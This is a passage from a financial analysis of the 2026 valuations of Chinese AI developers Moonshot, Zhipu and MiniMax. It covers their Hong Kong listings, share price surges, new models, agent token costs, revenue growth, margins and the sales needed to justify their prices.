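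Moonshot's May round also sold a tenth of the company. If its terms matched those in the standard example, the $20 billion valuation would correspond to a fair value of about $15.4 billion. If the valuation was overstated by the study's average, the fair value would be about $13.5 billion. Moonshot's terms are not public, but its investors probably have some protections, since Alibaba's annual report described its Moonshot stake as preferred shares and MiniMax's private investors had protections until that company listed. Moonshot's later application to list would normally reveal the terms, but the company filed it confidentially, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*.

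Terms can differ even between investors in the same round. When DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026, commercial investors including Tencent accepted a five-year lock-up and received no voting rights. A state fund got voting rights without a lock-up, according to a report cited by Gordon (2026) in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*.

Gornall and Strebulaev's method corrects only for the terms of the shares. If excited investors overpaid for Moonshot's preferred shares, the company was worth even less than these estimates. Protections that apply only in a sale or liquidation also lose value as a listing becomes more likely, because preferred shares usually convert to ordinary shares when a company goes public.

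More generous terms can also make a valuation appear to grow. In August 2008 the rocket company SpaceX raised its post-money valuation by 36% by promising new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell by 67%. Moonshot's rise was too large to have come from terms alone. Even the most overstated of the 135 companies they studied had a headline valuation only 3.5 times its fair value, and Moonshot's valuation went up 4.2 times. Moonshot also had less need to make such promises, because it had $1.4 billion in the bank and investors wanted more shares than it was selling.

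## How did MiniMax and Zhipu reach $30–40 billion after listing?

Zhipu and MiniMax listed on consecutive days in January 2026, each valued at about HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion). By mid-March their shares traded at five to just over six times the offer price. Most of that increase came in a few trading sessions in February and March.

### The terms of the listings

Both companies listed under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules, which admits "specialist technology" companies that cannot meet the ordinary profit, cash flow or revenue tests. By early February, only 17 of roughly 350 published applications used this route, according to Caixin Global's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). Trading began only about three weeks after the exchange's hearing. Zhipu had planned to list in mainland China and switched to Hong Kong only in December 2025.

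MiniMax listed on the exchange as a "pre-commercial" company, one with annual revenue below HK$250 million ($32 million). Its 2025 revenue exceeded that threshold, and in March the exchange agreed to drop the label, according to MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | January 8 | January 9 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
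| New shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Sum raised | HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) | HK$4.8 billion ($619 million) |
| Cornerstone commitments | About HK$3 billion | About HK$2.7 billion |
| Value at the offer price | HK$51.2 billion | HK$51.0 billion |

Zhipu's terms come from Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised its underwriters, and its value is based on the 440.2 million shares recorded in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026). MiniMax first proposed to sell 25.4 million shares at HK$151–165, with an option to add 15% if demand was strong. Caixin Global (2026) put the company's value at HK$50.4 billion on those terms. MiniMax took up the option and charged the top price, and the extra shares brought its value to about HK$51 billion. The offer price was about 40% more than private investors had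 paid in August 2025.

MiniMax also planned to stop taking institutional orders a day early because of strong demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* that institutions ordered 37 times the shares set aside for them, and the Hong Kong public ordered 1,837 times its allotment.

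The public orders for MiniMax shares overstate how much investors wanted to buy. MiniMax set aside only 5% of the original offering for the public, or 1.27 million shares worth about HK$209 million. Investors applied for 1,837 times that amount, or HK$385 billion, which is more than seven times the value of the whole company. Small investors in popular Hong Kong listings often borrow from their brokers and apply for far more than they expect to receive.

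The number of applicants is a better guide to demand. Caixin Global counted more than 400,000 retail investors. With a minimum order of 20 shares, the original public allocation could have given a minimum lot to only about 63,000 of them. The demand triggered a clawback, a rule that moves shares from institutions to the public, but many applicants must still have received nothing and could buy shares only once trading began.

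Expectations for Zhipu were lower. Just before it listed, one institutional investor cited a gain of only about 6% on the grey market, where brokers trade shares informally before official trading begins.

### The first three sessions

Zhipu closed its first day 13% above the offer price, according to China Daily's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026), while Zhang puts the gain at 14.4%. The lower figure fits the closing market capitalisation of HK$57.9 billion reported in The Executive Brief's *Zhipu overtakes MiniMax in Hong Kong AI debut aftermath*. Dividing that value by the number of shares in the company's filing gives a price of about HK$131.50, or 13.2% above the offer.

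Sources also disagree about MiniMax's closing price on its first day. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at HK$235.40 and closed at HK$345, up 109%, while Zhang reported a close of HK$335, up 103%. The higher price is almost certainly right. *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut* (Wang, 2026) gives a closing market capitalisation of HK$106.7 billion. At HK$345 a share, that implies 309.3 million shares, which agrees with the company's filings for the enlarged offering. Zhang's figures probably date from before the close, because Zhang put the day's highest gain at 108%, below the closing gain that RTHK reported after the session.

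Zhipu's shares rose another 20.6% that Friday, MiniMax's first day of trading. MiniMax still ended the day worth about $13.7 billion, compared with about $9 billion for Zhipu, although investors in the two offerings had valued the companies equally.

The following Monday, Zhipu gained 31.4% and MiniMax 15.4%, taking their market values past HK$90 billion and HK$120 billion respectively, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026). Soochow Securities had valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion, almost exactly its offer value, and Citic Securities had valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion. After three sessions, Zhipu was trading at nearly twice Soochow's estimate and MiniMax at more than twice Citic's.

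Steven Leung, an executive director at the broker UOB Kay Hian, told Bloomberg that both short-term speculators and long-term institutions were buying. Leung thought some of the money might be leaving the United States because of worries about an AI bubble there.

### From January to the end of March

The table gives closing prices where they are known. Several are calculated from reports by ET Net (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service that covers large price moves as they happen. Each report gives a price and the percentage change from the previous close. On February 9, for example, ET Net quoted Zhipu at HK$282.40, up 39%, so the previous close was about HK$203. The market capitalisations allow for slight growth in both companies' share counts after January.

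| 2026 | Zhipu price (HK$) | Zhipu value | MiniMax price (HK$) | MiniMax value | Reported that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | 131.5 | $7.4 billion | – | – | Zhipu lists |
| January 9 | 159 | $9.0 billion | 345 | $13.7 billion | MiniMax lists |
| January 12 | 208 | $11.8 billion | 398 | $15.8 billion | Both pass brokers' estimates |
| February 6 | 203 | $11.6 billion | – | – | Last close before the February rise |
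| February 13 | 485 | $27.7 billion | 680 | $27.4 billion | End of a week of new models |
| February 16 | 508 | $29.0 billion | 850 | $34.2 billion | MiniMax up 25% in a half-day session |
| February 20 | 725 | $41.4 billion | – | – | Zhipu up 42.7% after the Lunar New Year break |
| February 23 | 560 | $32.0 billion | – | – | Zhipu down 22.8% |
| March 3 | – | – | 821 | $33.0 billion | MiniMax up 9.1% after annual results |
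| March 6 | 532 | $30.4 billion | 805 | $32.4 billion | Last close before the OpenClaw rally |
| March 9 | 575 | $32.9 billion | 997 | $40.1 billion | MiniMax up 24% |
| March 10 | – | – | 1,220 | $49.1 billion | MiniMax passes Baidu |
| March 17 | 622 | $35.5 billion | 1,033 | $41.5 billion | Last close before MiniMax's record |
| March 18 | 742.5 | $42.4 billion | 1,238 | $49.8 billion | MiniMax reaches HK$1,328 during the day |

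Zhipu's share price on February 6 was slightly below its January 12 close. Both companies released new models the following week, and by Friday Zhipu's shares had gained about 120% and MiniMax's about 40%, according to *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by China Daily. ET Net's quotes imply that Zhipu rose nearly 140% from one Friday's close to the next. Bloomberg may have used a lower price from earlier in Friday's trading.

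Bloomberg linked the rise to several events besides the new models. Zhipu had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% and hired advisers for a second listing, on Shanghai's Star Market. Investors also expected a release from DeepSeek over the Lunar New Year holiday. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, said many retail investors were interested because the two companies were among the first Chinese model developers to list. By then Zhipu's shares had passed JPMorgan's end-of-year target of HK$400. Bloomberg also noted that thin trading might be amplifying the price swings.

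On February 16, MiniMax closed up 25% and Zhipu 4.7%, according to China Daily's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026). The exchange then shut for the holiday. Zhipu had its best day of the quarter when the exchange reopened on February 20, and its worst day in the next session, according to the share statistics site PortfoliosLab.

Zhipu's share price rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level in the seven sessions from February 9 to 20. On March 18 it was only 2% higher than on February 20, although it had fallen by more than a quarter in between. Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026) records the low point in the table, HK$532 on March 6. So nearly all of Zhipu's rise between mid-January and mid-March happened in those seven sessions.

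MiniMax rose in two bursts. ET Net quoted its shares at about HK$513 on February 11, and three sessions later they closed near HK$850 before drifting lower. MiniMax and Zhipu were worth about $63 billion together on February 27, the same as on February 16. *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu, 2026) reported that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 21% on the morning of March 3, but more than half of that gain was lost by the close.

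The second burst came on March 9 and 10, when MiniMax's shares gained a total of 51%. In *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*, Jiang attributed part of the rise to OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for a user. OpenClaw needs a model to run on, and MiniMax was one of its officially supported suppliers. On February 26, the company had also launched MaxClaw, a cloud assistant built on OpenClaw.

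MiniMax's shares reached their highest price of the quarter, HK$1,328, in the early afternoon of March 18, according to ET Net. They closed at HK$1,238, still up about 20% on the day. It was also the first day the shares traded without the "pre-commercial" marker in their name. The change probably had little to do with the rise, since MiniMax had announced it five days earlier and Zhipu's shares rose almost as much. By 11 the next morning, MiniMax's shares had fallen 9%, according to ET Net's price page.

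Zhipu gained 20.6% in March, according to PortfoliosLab. If the site counts monthly returns from the offer price, Zhipu's shares ended the month near HK$672, which valued the company at about $38 billion. Both companies kept most of their gains into April. Fortune (2026) reported on April 12 that Zhipu's shares were more than 570% above their offer price (above about HK$779) and MiniMax's were more than 470% above theirs (above about HK$940).

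### What "$30–40 billion" meant

The $30–40 billion range comes from Bloomberg's March 14 report on Moonshot's fundraising, which described where Zhipu and MiniMax had recently been trading. The range fit Zhipu, which was worth about $30 billion on March 6 and $36 billion on March 17. It was a little low for MiniMax, which rose from $32 billion on March 6 to $49 billion on March 10 and was still above $41 billion on March 17. Both companies were worth less than $30 billion as recently as February 13, and Zhipu was worth less than $12 billion a week before that.

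By the close on March 17, Zhipu's shares had risen 435% from their offer price and MiniMax's had risen 526%. At the next day's close, the highest in the table for each company, the gains were 539% and 650%. MiniMax's shares were briefly up 705% at their peak of HK$1,328.

Few investors could have earned the full gain, because it required getting shares in the offering. Someone who bought at the first day's close had made 373% on Zhipu by March 17 but only 199% on MiniMax. MiniMax did better for investors in the offering because so much of its rise came on the first day.

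Unlike Moonshot's funding rounds, the rise in Hong Kong brought almost no new money into the companies. MiniMax's market capitalisation grew by about HK$273 billion between the offering and March 17. Its listing raised HK$4.8 billion, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* by Davis Polk, its lawyers. The underwriters could also buy up to 4.4 million more shares at the offer price in the weeks after the listing. The growth in MiniMax's share count suggests they bought them all, which would have brought in another HK$0.7 billion.

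### Baidu and the wider market

MiniMax overtook Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, in market value on March 10, according to GMT Eight's *The “Lobster” Era Brings A Boon For Large Model Companies* (2026). MiniMax's shares fell 6.5% the next day, but the company was still worth HK$352.2 billion, compared with Baidu's HK$338.3 billion. Zhang and Liu report in *MiniMax’s Market Value Tops Baidu’s After Chinese AI Startup’s Stock Surge* that Baidu's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, more than 230 times MiniMax's $79 million. Baidu made a net profit of about $814 million, while MiniMax had an adjusted loss of $251 million.

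MiniMax was worth more than Baidu only briefly, according to a later Fortune article. By March 17, MiniMax was worth about HK$324 billion, less than Baidu had been worth on March 11.

A general rise in Hong Kong technology shares cannot explain the February gains. In the week Zhipu's shares more than doubled, the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks 30 large technology companies listed in the city, was little changed. But established internet and software companies still made up most of the index in late March, according to GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI New Narrative*, so investors could buy heavily into a few new AI shares without moving it much.

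Other new listings are a closer comparison, and several also rose sharply. The chip designer Shanghai Biren rose 76% on its first day in Hong Kong on January 2, a week before MiniMax listed. The chipmakers Moore Threads and MetaX had multiplied in value on their first days in Shanghai in December. Investors were paying high prices for newly listed Chinese AI companies, including ones that did not develop language models.

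## How much of the demand came from new models and rising sales?

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax each released a new model between late January and mid-February 2026, and their sales then grew quickly. If investors had kept paying as much per dollar of sales as they did at the January listings, sales growth would account for about half of Zhipu's mid-March market value and about a quarter of MiniMax's. The rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

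### The three models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained K2, a text-only model, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The new model could therefore also work from pictures and video.

K2.5 also introduced Agent Swarm, in which one copy of the model divides a large task among other copies, called sub-agents, that work at the same time. Moonshot trained only the coordinating copy, because a wrong final answer does not show which sub-agent made the mistake. At first Moonshot gave the coordinator extra reward for creating sub-agents, since otherwise it tended to do everything itself. Moonshot also rewarded it when sub-agents finished their parts, which discouraged it from creating pointless ones. Both rewards were then phased out, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result. In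 searches across many sources, the swarm worked up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

Moonshot's K2.5 was the best open-weight model when the testing firm Artificial Analysis assessed it on January 27, and only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better. The firm's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) estimated that the model would beat Zhipu's GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader, on 66% of office tasks such as preparing presentations. Running the firm's main tests on K2.5 cost $371, which was less than a quarter of the cost for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 but more than five times the cost for DeepSeek V3.2.

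K2.5 kept its lead for 15 days. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.7. A language model normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, but GLM-5 uses a technique from DeepSeek to pick out the earlier tokens that matter most. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report, estimates that this cuts the computation for that step by a third to a half on long texts. It also reports an average gain of about 20% over GLM-4.7 across eight benchmarks.

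Independent tests also found a large improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026), published on February 11, gave GLM-5 50 points on the firm's general index, against 42 for GLM-4.7. No open-weight model had reached 50 before. Much of the gain came from GLM-5 declining to answer when it lacked the relevant facts. The model still could not take images as input.

MiniMax's M2.5 was a smaller advance. It scored 42 on the same index, two points more than M2.1 and well behind GLM-5 and K2.5, which scored 47. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) found that it was better than M2.1 at multi-step work but guessed more often when it lacked the facts to answer. Its main attraction was price. MiniMax reported that M2.5 could complete a coding task for a tenth of what Claude Opus 4.6 cost. In MiniMax's own testing, M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

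Newer models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3, have since replaced all three.

Test scores explain some of the share price movements. Zhipu's shares more than doubled in the week it released GLM-5, and China Daily linked the rise to the model's first place among open-weight models. But the shares had already jumped 39% on February 9, two days before Artificial Analysis published its result, so some investors were probably buying in anticipation. Scores poorly explain MiniMax's valuation, since its model ranked lowest of the three but the company's market value was higher than Zhipu's by mid-March.

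### OpenClaw and why agents use so many tokens

M2.5 suited OpenClaw, the free AI agent behind MiniMax's rally in March. *Generative AI Digest* (Johnston and Incera, 2026) describes how OpenClaw grew from one person's side project into one of the most widely used personal agents. It runs on the user's computer, where it can open files and operate other programs. Users usually connect it to a model through an API and pay for the tokens.

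Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to enter a year of invoices in a spreadsheet. OpenClaw sends the model the request and a list of the tools it can use. The model replies with a first step, such as opening a folder. OpenClaw carries it out and sends back the result, and the model replies with the next step. The model keeps no memory between calls, so OpenClaw has to send the earlier steps again each time. The total input is:

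total input tokens = n × s + k × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of calls, s is the number of tokens in the first call and k is the number of tokens each step adds. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, a task of 50 calls uses 2.95 million input tokens. A task of 100 calls uses 10.9 million, almost four times as many. These invented numbers are realistic for coding, since MiniMax found that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens on each SWE-bench Verified task.

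The developer's income grows less than the token count because most of the input is repeated, and companies charge less for repeated text. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* lists K2.5's prices as $0.60 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million for input the system has recently processed, and $3 per million output tokens. If the model writes 500 tokens in each call, the 50-call task costs about 42 cents. A chat question with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs less than a fifth of a cent. The agent task uses about 3,000 times as many tokens as the question but brings in only about 235 times as much money.

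Agent Swarm can increase the bill further. If a coordinator takes one step and then starts ten sub-agents that each take 20 steps in parallel, the user pays for 201 steps while waiting only as long as 21 would take.

Cheap models benefit most from agent work, because a tenfold difference in price matters much more to someone running an agent all day than to someone asking an occasional question. MiniMax charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for the standard M2.5, so a user could save a lot by accepting a somewhat weaker model.

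All three companies also sold agents directly. In February, Moonshot launched Kimi Claw, which runs OpenClaw on Moonshot's servers so that users don't have to install the program or leave a computer on. MiniMax launched MaxClaw later that month, and Zhipu launched a subscription called the Claw Plan in March. The Claw Plan gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology, although it cost 20% more than Zhipu's coding subscription. But Zhipu's managers said on an earnings call that agents were "still early in revenue terms", according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026).

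### Token use by model

Weekly figures from the request-routing service OpenRouter gave investors an early sign of demand. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What's the Reason?*, Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of February 9–15, while American models processed 2.94 trillion. This was the first week Chinese models led. The next week, Chinese models processed 5.16 trillion tokens and American models 2.7 trillion.

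MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, put its use at 2.45 trillion tokens in one week, up nearly 200%, and attributed the growth to coding. At the end of February, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave a lower weekly figure for M2.5, about 1.7 trillion tokens, and put K2.5 and GLM-5 at more than 600 billion each.

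M2.5's popularity helps explain why investors were so keen on MiniMax despite the model's modest test scores, but it brought in little money. According to LongPort, Goldman Sachs estimated that average use on OpenRouter over four weeks would give MiniMax an ARR of only about $40 million. That is roughly a quarter of the company-wide ARR MiniMax reported in February. Because M2.5 is open-weight, other companies, such as Fireworks and Novita, also sell access to it, and MiniMax may earn nothing when developers use it through them.

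Developers also change models quickly. By March 23, models from Xiaomi and StepFun had overtaken M2.5 (Lv, 2026, *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*). Lv's list of the five Chinese models in the top nine does not include K2.5, which had been near the top a month earlier. Yet Moonshot's ARR roughly doubled between early March and April. OpenRouter's rankings are therefore a weak guide to a company's total sales, since many customers buy from the company directly.

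### The sales figures

| Company | ARR | When | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | More than $100 million | Early March | Not specified | Unnamed sources |
| Moonshot | More than $200 million | April | Not specified | An investor |
| Zhipu | $250 million | March | API and coding subscriptions | The company |
| MiniMax | More than $150 million | February | Whole company | The company |
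| MiniMax | $400 million | April | Whole company | Sacra's estimate |

Moonshot's figures are the least certain. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) attributes the first to people who spoke to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The second comes from Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan's venture arm, whom TechNode quoted in May. Wang's firm led Moonshot's funding round that month, so it had access to good information but also a reason to promote the company.

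Zhipu gave the most detail. Its managers said that API ARR grew 60-fold in the twelve months to March 2026 and nearly tenfold between March and December 2025, which leaves roughly sixfold growth for the first quarter of 2026. Mo and Chen of Reuters reported that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% during that quarter and that the number of calls grew fivefold.

Together, those two increases would have raised sales about ninefold, but ARR grew only sixfold, so income per call seems to have risen by only about 20%. One likely reason is that subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so extra calls within their allowance bring in no extra money. Zhipu also raised its prices in stages from February, and repeated input may have made up a larger share of the tokens. Most of its sales growth came from greater use, although customers kept buying at higher prices.

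Zhipu's managers attributed this to the kind of work customers were doing. They argued that customers who want cheap answers to simple questions will leave when the price rises, but companies using the model to build software care more about whether it works. They had only about half a quarter of evidence after the increases. Computing power was also scarce, and the managers estimated that major customers wanted one to two times as many calls each day as Zhipu could handle. A company with more demand than it can serve can raise prices and lose some customers without selling less.

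Zhipu's later accounts support its March figure, which works out at about 142 million yuan a month, and show that March was not a brief peak. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* records API revenue of 825 million yuan for the half-year, an average of 138 million yuan a month.

The same accounts suggest that growth slowed after March. If monthly revenue in January and February was between December's level of about 25 million yuan and March's 142 million, it averaged between 133 million and 211 million yuan from April to June. The higher figure is about one and a half times March's revenue, which was about six times December's.

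MiniMax's $150 million ARR is the closest equivalent to Zhipu's, but it includes income from apps such as Talkie and Hailuo. API and other business services made up only 32.8% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, or $26 million, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* reports that daily token use of MiniMax's M2 models in February was more than six times the December level. Total sales grew far less, by about 50% in two months, based on the estimate in Sacra's *MiniMax* that annualised revenue was $100 million at the end of 2025.

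### Did Moonshot sell more in a month than in all of 2025?

According to accounts of Moonshot's fundraising in March, the company's sales in a single month had exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. An ARR of $100 million is about $8.3 million a month, so if "sales" meant revenue, Moonshot must have earned less than $8.3 million in all of 2025.

Moonshot has not published its 2025 revenue, but such a low figure is unlikely. Zhipu's API business earned about $28 million that year, and MiniMax's business services earned nearly as much. Moonshot had a popular model on OpenRouter from July, and its investors valued it at more than $3 billion. Even at April's ARR of $200 million, its monthly revenue would have been about $17 million, well below what Zhipu's API business earned in all of 2025.

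The claim is easier to believe if "sales" meant bookings, the total value of contracts that customers sign in a period. Suppose a customer agrees in February to buy $24 million of API access over the next year and pays in advance. Moonshot records $24 million of bookings and receives the cash in February, but it can count the money as revenue only as it provides the service. If the customer uses the service evenly, that comes to $2 million a month, or an ARR of $24 million.

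CnTechPost reported that some business customers had offered Moonshot prepayments and spending commitments worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computing power. One or two such contracts could have taken a month's bookings above the previous year's revenue. Annual subscriptions paid in advance would have a similar effect. The claim may therefore be accurate for bookings but is probably wrong for revenue.

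### How much of the price rise sales can explain

Comparing a company's growth in value with its growth in sales shows how much more investors were paying for each dollar of sales. The comparison below uses annualised sales. Zhipu's figure at both dates is the API's ARR plus $78 million, its total on-premises revenue for 2025, because investors were buying the whole company.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot |
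|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | $6.6 billion (January offering) | $6.5 billion (January offering) | $4.3 billion (December round) |
| Value in mid-March | $35.5 billion | $41.5 billion | $18 billion (asking price) |
| Growth in value | 5.4 times | 6.4 times | 4.2 times |
| Annualised sales at the end of 2025 | About $120 million | About $100 million | Not known |
| Annualised sales in February or March | About $330 million | More than $150 million | More than $100 million |
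| Growth in sales | 2.7 times | 1.5 times | Not known |

At the price per dollar of sales that investors paid in the January offering, Zhipu would have been worth about $18 billion in March, half its actual market value. MiniMax would have been worth just under $10 billion, about a quarter of its actual value. The MiniMax estimate is less reliable because it depends on Sacra's figure for the end of 2025 and on an ARR from February, a month before the share price in the table. If Sacra is also right that MiniMax's annualised revenue reached $400 million in April, sales growth up to then would account for about $26 billion, or 63% of the March value, though investors in March could only have guessed at that growth.

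Investors can reasonably pay more per dollar of sales for a company whose sales are growing sixfold a year than for one growing more slowly, because it will probably earn more later. But investors who already expected rapid growth when they bought in January should not have raised their valuation by as much as sales rose. The half and the quarter attributed to sales growth may therefore be too high.

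The timing of the rises also suggests that investors relied heavily on expectations. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading, weeks before it released M2.5 or reported its February ARR. Zhipu disclosed its $250 million ARR on March 31, almost six weeks after the seven trading sessions in which most of its rise occurred. During those sessions, investors could see the new model, the higher subscription price and the token counts, but not how much customers were paying in total.

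MiniMax's shares rose more on excitement about OpenClaw than on sales figures. They closed up 9.1% after the company announced its annual results and $150 million ARR, then gained 51% in two days of the OpenClaw rally the following week.

Moonshot's investors also paid for growth in advance. In March, the company sought money at a valuation of $18 billion, about 180 times its ARR. When investors agreed to a pre-money valuation of $18 billion in May, ARR had doubled and the multiple had fallen to about 90. The valuation did not rise with the faster sales growth, which suggests that the March price had already included it.

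Zhipu's managers argued that there was room for much more growth by comparing software developers' salaries with their spending on AI. They said an American developer earning about $130,000 a year might pay for two or three AI subscriptions at $200 a month each, or roughly 5% of salary. The same share of an average Chinese technology worker's $33,000 salary would be about $138 a month, far more than Chinese companies were charging. But this calculation applies the spending habits of Americans who buy several of the most expensive subscriptions to an average Chinese worker. It is a rough guide to how high prices could go for keen users, but it doesn't show how many people would pay them.

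## Could these companies earn enough to justify the prices?

At their growth rates in the first half of 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax were on course to reach the sales needed to justify a $35 billion valuation. Neither was close to a profit, and each spent more than twice its revenue on research. Moonshot has not published accounts, so most of the evidence comes from its two listed rivals.

### Revenue, margins and research costs

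The table below converts Zhipu's figures at 6.83 yuan to the dollar. Zhipu's 2025 figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its 2026 figures come from iFeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) and Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). MiniMax's figures come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left for research and other expenses after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an API are mostly computing power.

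| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $106 million | $140 million | $79 million | $117 million |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $465 million | $312 million | $253 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $690 million | $303 million | $1,872 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $466 million | $287 million | $251 million | $293 million |

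Both companies sold more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, but their gross margins fell. Zhipu's had already dropped from 56% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. That year, its on-premises deployment business had a gross margin of 48.8%, while its API business, where Zhipu pays for the computing, had a margin of 18.9%. By the first half of 2026 the API business brought in 86.5% of revenue, which pulled the overall margin down.

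MiniMax described its 17.9% margin as an improvement because it had earned only 12.1% in the first half of 2025. But subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year ones gives a margin of about 34% for the second half of 2025, so the margin roughly halved in the next six months. Over the same period, the API and other business services grew from about a third of MiniMax's revenue to 63%, and they probably earn less per dollar of sales than its apps do.

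Staff costs give a rough idea of how much research money goes on computing. MiniMax paid its employees $84 million in 2025, including share awards. Even if all of them had worked in research, two-thirds of the research budget would have gone on something else. The same calculation gives a non-staff share of at least 77% for MiniMax in the first half of 2026 and at least 57% for Zhipu in 2025. MiniMax attributes most of the growth in its research budget to cloud services for training models.

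### Why MiniMax's reported loss was so large

MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, about 24 times its revenue. Of that loss, $1.59 billion was a non-cash accounting charge, nearly all of it from the company's preferred shares.

Because MiniMax's preferred shares carried redemption rights until it listed, accounting rules treated them as debt. Each year MiniMax had to estimate what the shares were worth and record any increase as a loss, so a rise in the company's valuation added to its reported losses.

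MiniMax had about 171 million of these preferred shares. Investors had paid $12.28 a share in the December 2024 round. By the end of 2025, MiniMax valued the shares at about $21 each, close to its upcoming listing price, which brought the liability to $3.6 billion. When the company listed on January 9, the preferred shares turned into ordinary ones and the liability disappeared. MiniMax recorded a final charge of $31 million for the first days of January. If the shares had still counted as debt on March 17, when the price was HK$1,033, the rise since the listing would have added about $19 billion to the company's reported loss.

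MiniMax's adjusted loss of $251 million leaves out this charge, along with $24 million of share awards to staff and $7 million of listing costs. It is a much better guide to what the business was losing.

Zhipu also had a charge for investors' shares, but it was 937 million yuan ($137 million), only a fifth of the company's loss. Comparing the two companies' reported losses is therefore misleading. MiniMax's was 2.7 times Zhipu's, but its adjusted loss was little more than half of Zhipu's.

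The 2026 results also looked better because these charges had disappeared. Zhipu's net loss for the first half shrank by 12%, and Yicai's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares were up 2.9% by lunchtime the day after the results came out. But the adjusted loss grew by 12%, from 1.75 billion yuan to 1.96 billion.

Adjusted losses also have a weakness, because they exclude share-based pay. Zhipu's share awards cost 558 million yuan in 2025, up from 24 million in 2024. These awards use no cash, but they dilute existing shareholders.

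### The revenue that $35 billion requires

An investor who buys into a company at $35 billion needs it to be worth more later. How much revenue that takes depends on the return the investor wants and on what other investors will pay for each dollar of sales by then:

required revenue = value today × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ future price-to-sales multiple

Suppose the investor wants a 15% annual return for five years and expects the company to be worth 10 times its fifth-year revenue at the end. The company must then be worth $35 billion × 1.15⁵, or $70.4 billion, which requires fifth-year revenue of about $7 billion.

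MiniMax's revenue was $79 million in 2025, so it would have to grow 89-fold, or by 145% a year, to reach $7 billion in 2030. At that rate, revenue would be $194 million in 2026, $476 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. Zhipu starts with more revenue, so it would have to grow by 131% a year.

If investors in 2031 will pay only 5 times sales, the revenue required doubles to $14.1 billion. The required growth rate rises less, to 182% a year, because the extra growth is spread over five years. A lower multiple is quite plausible, since investors usually pay less per dollar of sales once growth slows. Sacra calculates that in October 2026, after a steep fall in its shares, MiniMax was worth about 10 times its annualised August revenue, even though it was still growing very quickly.

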